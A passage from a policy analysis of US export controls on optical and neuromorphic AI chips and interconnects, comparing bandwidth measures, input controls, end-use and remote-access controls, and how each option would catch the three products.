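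A limit on memory bandwidth would also have to account for capacity. Each NorthPole card can read its on-chip memory at 13 terabytes per second, almost four times the H100's rate for external memory, although its TPP is about a tenth of the H100's. But that memory holds only 192 megabytes, so a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights would need 37 cards.

The United States already controls high-bandwidth memory under 3A090.c if it delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of package area. Memory that delivers 300 gigabytes per second is controlled in a 100-square-millimeter package, where its density is 3, but not in a 150-square-millimeter package, where its density is exactly 2. Designers of analog and optical computers can avoid such a limit even more simply by keeping the weights in the circuits that multiply by them, which may leave no memory traffic to measure.

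Peak operations are still the most practical measure for the optical accelerator. The other measures are better guides to some uses, but they depend on software, settings or memory design, which are easier to change after a sale than the number of multipliers on a chip.

### Controlling what goes into the machines

Another approach is to control photonic wafers, lasers, design tools and factory equipment. Officials can watch a few suppliers more easily than thousands of buyers, and one control can affect every design that depends on the same input. Even the Semiconductor Industry Association suggested that officials start from a specific threat and work backward to the "chokepoint" technologies behind it.

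The House Select Committee on China included photonics equipment in its 2024 request. Lawmakers from both parties have since pressed for stricter controls on chipmaking tools in general. In a letter of 9 February 2026, they asked the administration to work more closely with allies (Office of Gregory W. Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter*, 2026). Business Standard (2026) reports that the signatories want countrywide restrictions on all key equipment and parts that China "cannot produce indigenously".

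Photonics does badly on the lawmakers' test. Designers can use older processes for the optical parts, and China already has a production line for lithium niobate chips. The committee's 2024 letter cites the president of SinTone, a photonics company in Beijing, who told Chinese media that the company's chips need only materials and equipment already available in China. China would find it harder to replace the fast electronics and memory around the optical core, but existing controls already cover much of that.

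Input controls would also burden unrelated industries. The same laser can be used in a telephone network, a medical instrument or an optical computer, and the same design program can lay out a switch or a multiplier. Several optics and physics societies asked BIS in 2019 not to restrict the ordinary technologies that quantum researchers depend on. They warned that American companies could lose access to equipment they need from abroad if two-way trade stopped.

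Triolo argues against equipment controls more broadly, arguing that they cost American toolmakers sales and research money while Chinese rivals use the protected market to improve. Triolo also blames American chip controls for China's licensing of rare earths, which American companies need for magnets. CSIS adds that controls on conventional chips could push China to invest more in photonics. Triolo's firm advises companies with a stake in the outcome, but a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that Triolo cites also found significant costs for American suppliers.

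The learning chip can use an old process and needs no laser, so photonics controls don't cover it at all. Controls on fast converters and memory might slow a Chinese maker of the optical accelerator. Controls on lasers could affect the interconnect, but China's strength in optical modules suggests Chinese makers would find substitutes.

### Controlling the use

A learning chip that is harmless in a hearing aid could be dangerous in a missile. Controls on uses and users address that difference directly. The Semiconductor Industry Association preferred them for some concerns because they don't burden a whole industry. BIS already takes this approach in its military end-use rules and in the November 2026 limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

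The policy has support in Congress too. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a 2026 memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a bill to clarify that export controls can cover some remote use of chips in American data centers. The memo calls cloud access a "path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy the chips. In August 2026, the House Select Committee on China also urged BIS to make sure chipmakers check their customers properly.

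The best reply is that officials can't easily see what happens after a sale. IST says the conditions on H200 exports are difficult to audit once the chips are in China, and that controls on remote access would require cloud companies to check their customers' identities much more closely. It asks whether intelligence agencies may now be best placed to make enforcement credible.

This weakness matters most for the learning chip. A maker might sell a million of them through distributors for a few dollars each, and nobody could track where they all went. Use controls would still apply to sales to a known military buyer.

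Use controls suit the optical accelerator better, because large data centers are hard to hide. At a TPP of 20,000 each, 600 accelerators would reach the November rule's limit of 12 million. But the rule counts only hardware in certain entries, so if the accelerator falls outside them, an operator could rent out any number without reaching the limit.

The interconnect adds nothing to the total either, although an operator may need it to run thousands of GPUs as one machine. BIS could require a license to supply such links to a data center that is over the limit. That rule would be much narrower than a control on all optical links and would not affect most telecom companies.

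### What each option catches

| Option | Learning chip | Optical accelerator | Interconnect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 4A004 as it is | Yes | Probably not | No | Licenses for slow chips and disputes over definitions |
| Name silicon photonics on the list | No | Yes | Yes | Licenses for ordinary telecom parts |
| Add a floor to 4A004 | No | Not without a new definition | No | A new way of counting spikes and light |
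| Delete 4A004 | No | Only if 3A090 covers analog chips | No | No list control on small chips that learn |
| Extend TPP to analog and optical chips | No | Yes | No | Testing, and makers who split their chips |
| Control inputs | No | Partly | Partly | Lost sales and faster Chinese substitution |
| Control uses and remote access | Known military buyers only | Yes, if the list also covers it | Only with a new rule | Audits and customer checks |

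The table does not include 4A003.g, which may cover the interconnect under any of these options.

The controls don't necessarily need to cover all three products. The case for controlling the learning chip everywhere is weak. An optical accelerator that outperforms an H100, however, would raise the same concerns as the H100. The interconnect is the hardest to judge because its effect depends almost entirely on the machines it connects.

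The options also differ in how easily the United States could adopt them. BIS can change 3A090 on its own, because the entry is American. It could probably narrow 4A004 alone too, as it apparently did with neural network chips, but other Wassenaar members would keep the old text until all of them agreed to change it. An American company could then sell the learning chip to India or China without a license, while a German competitor would still have to apply for one.
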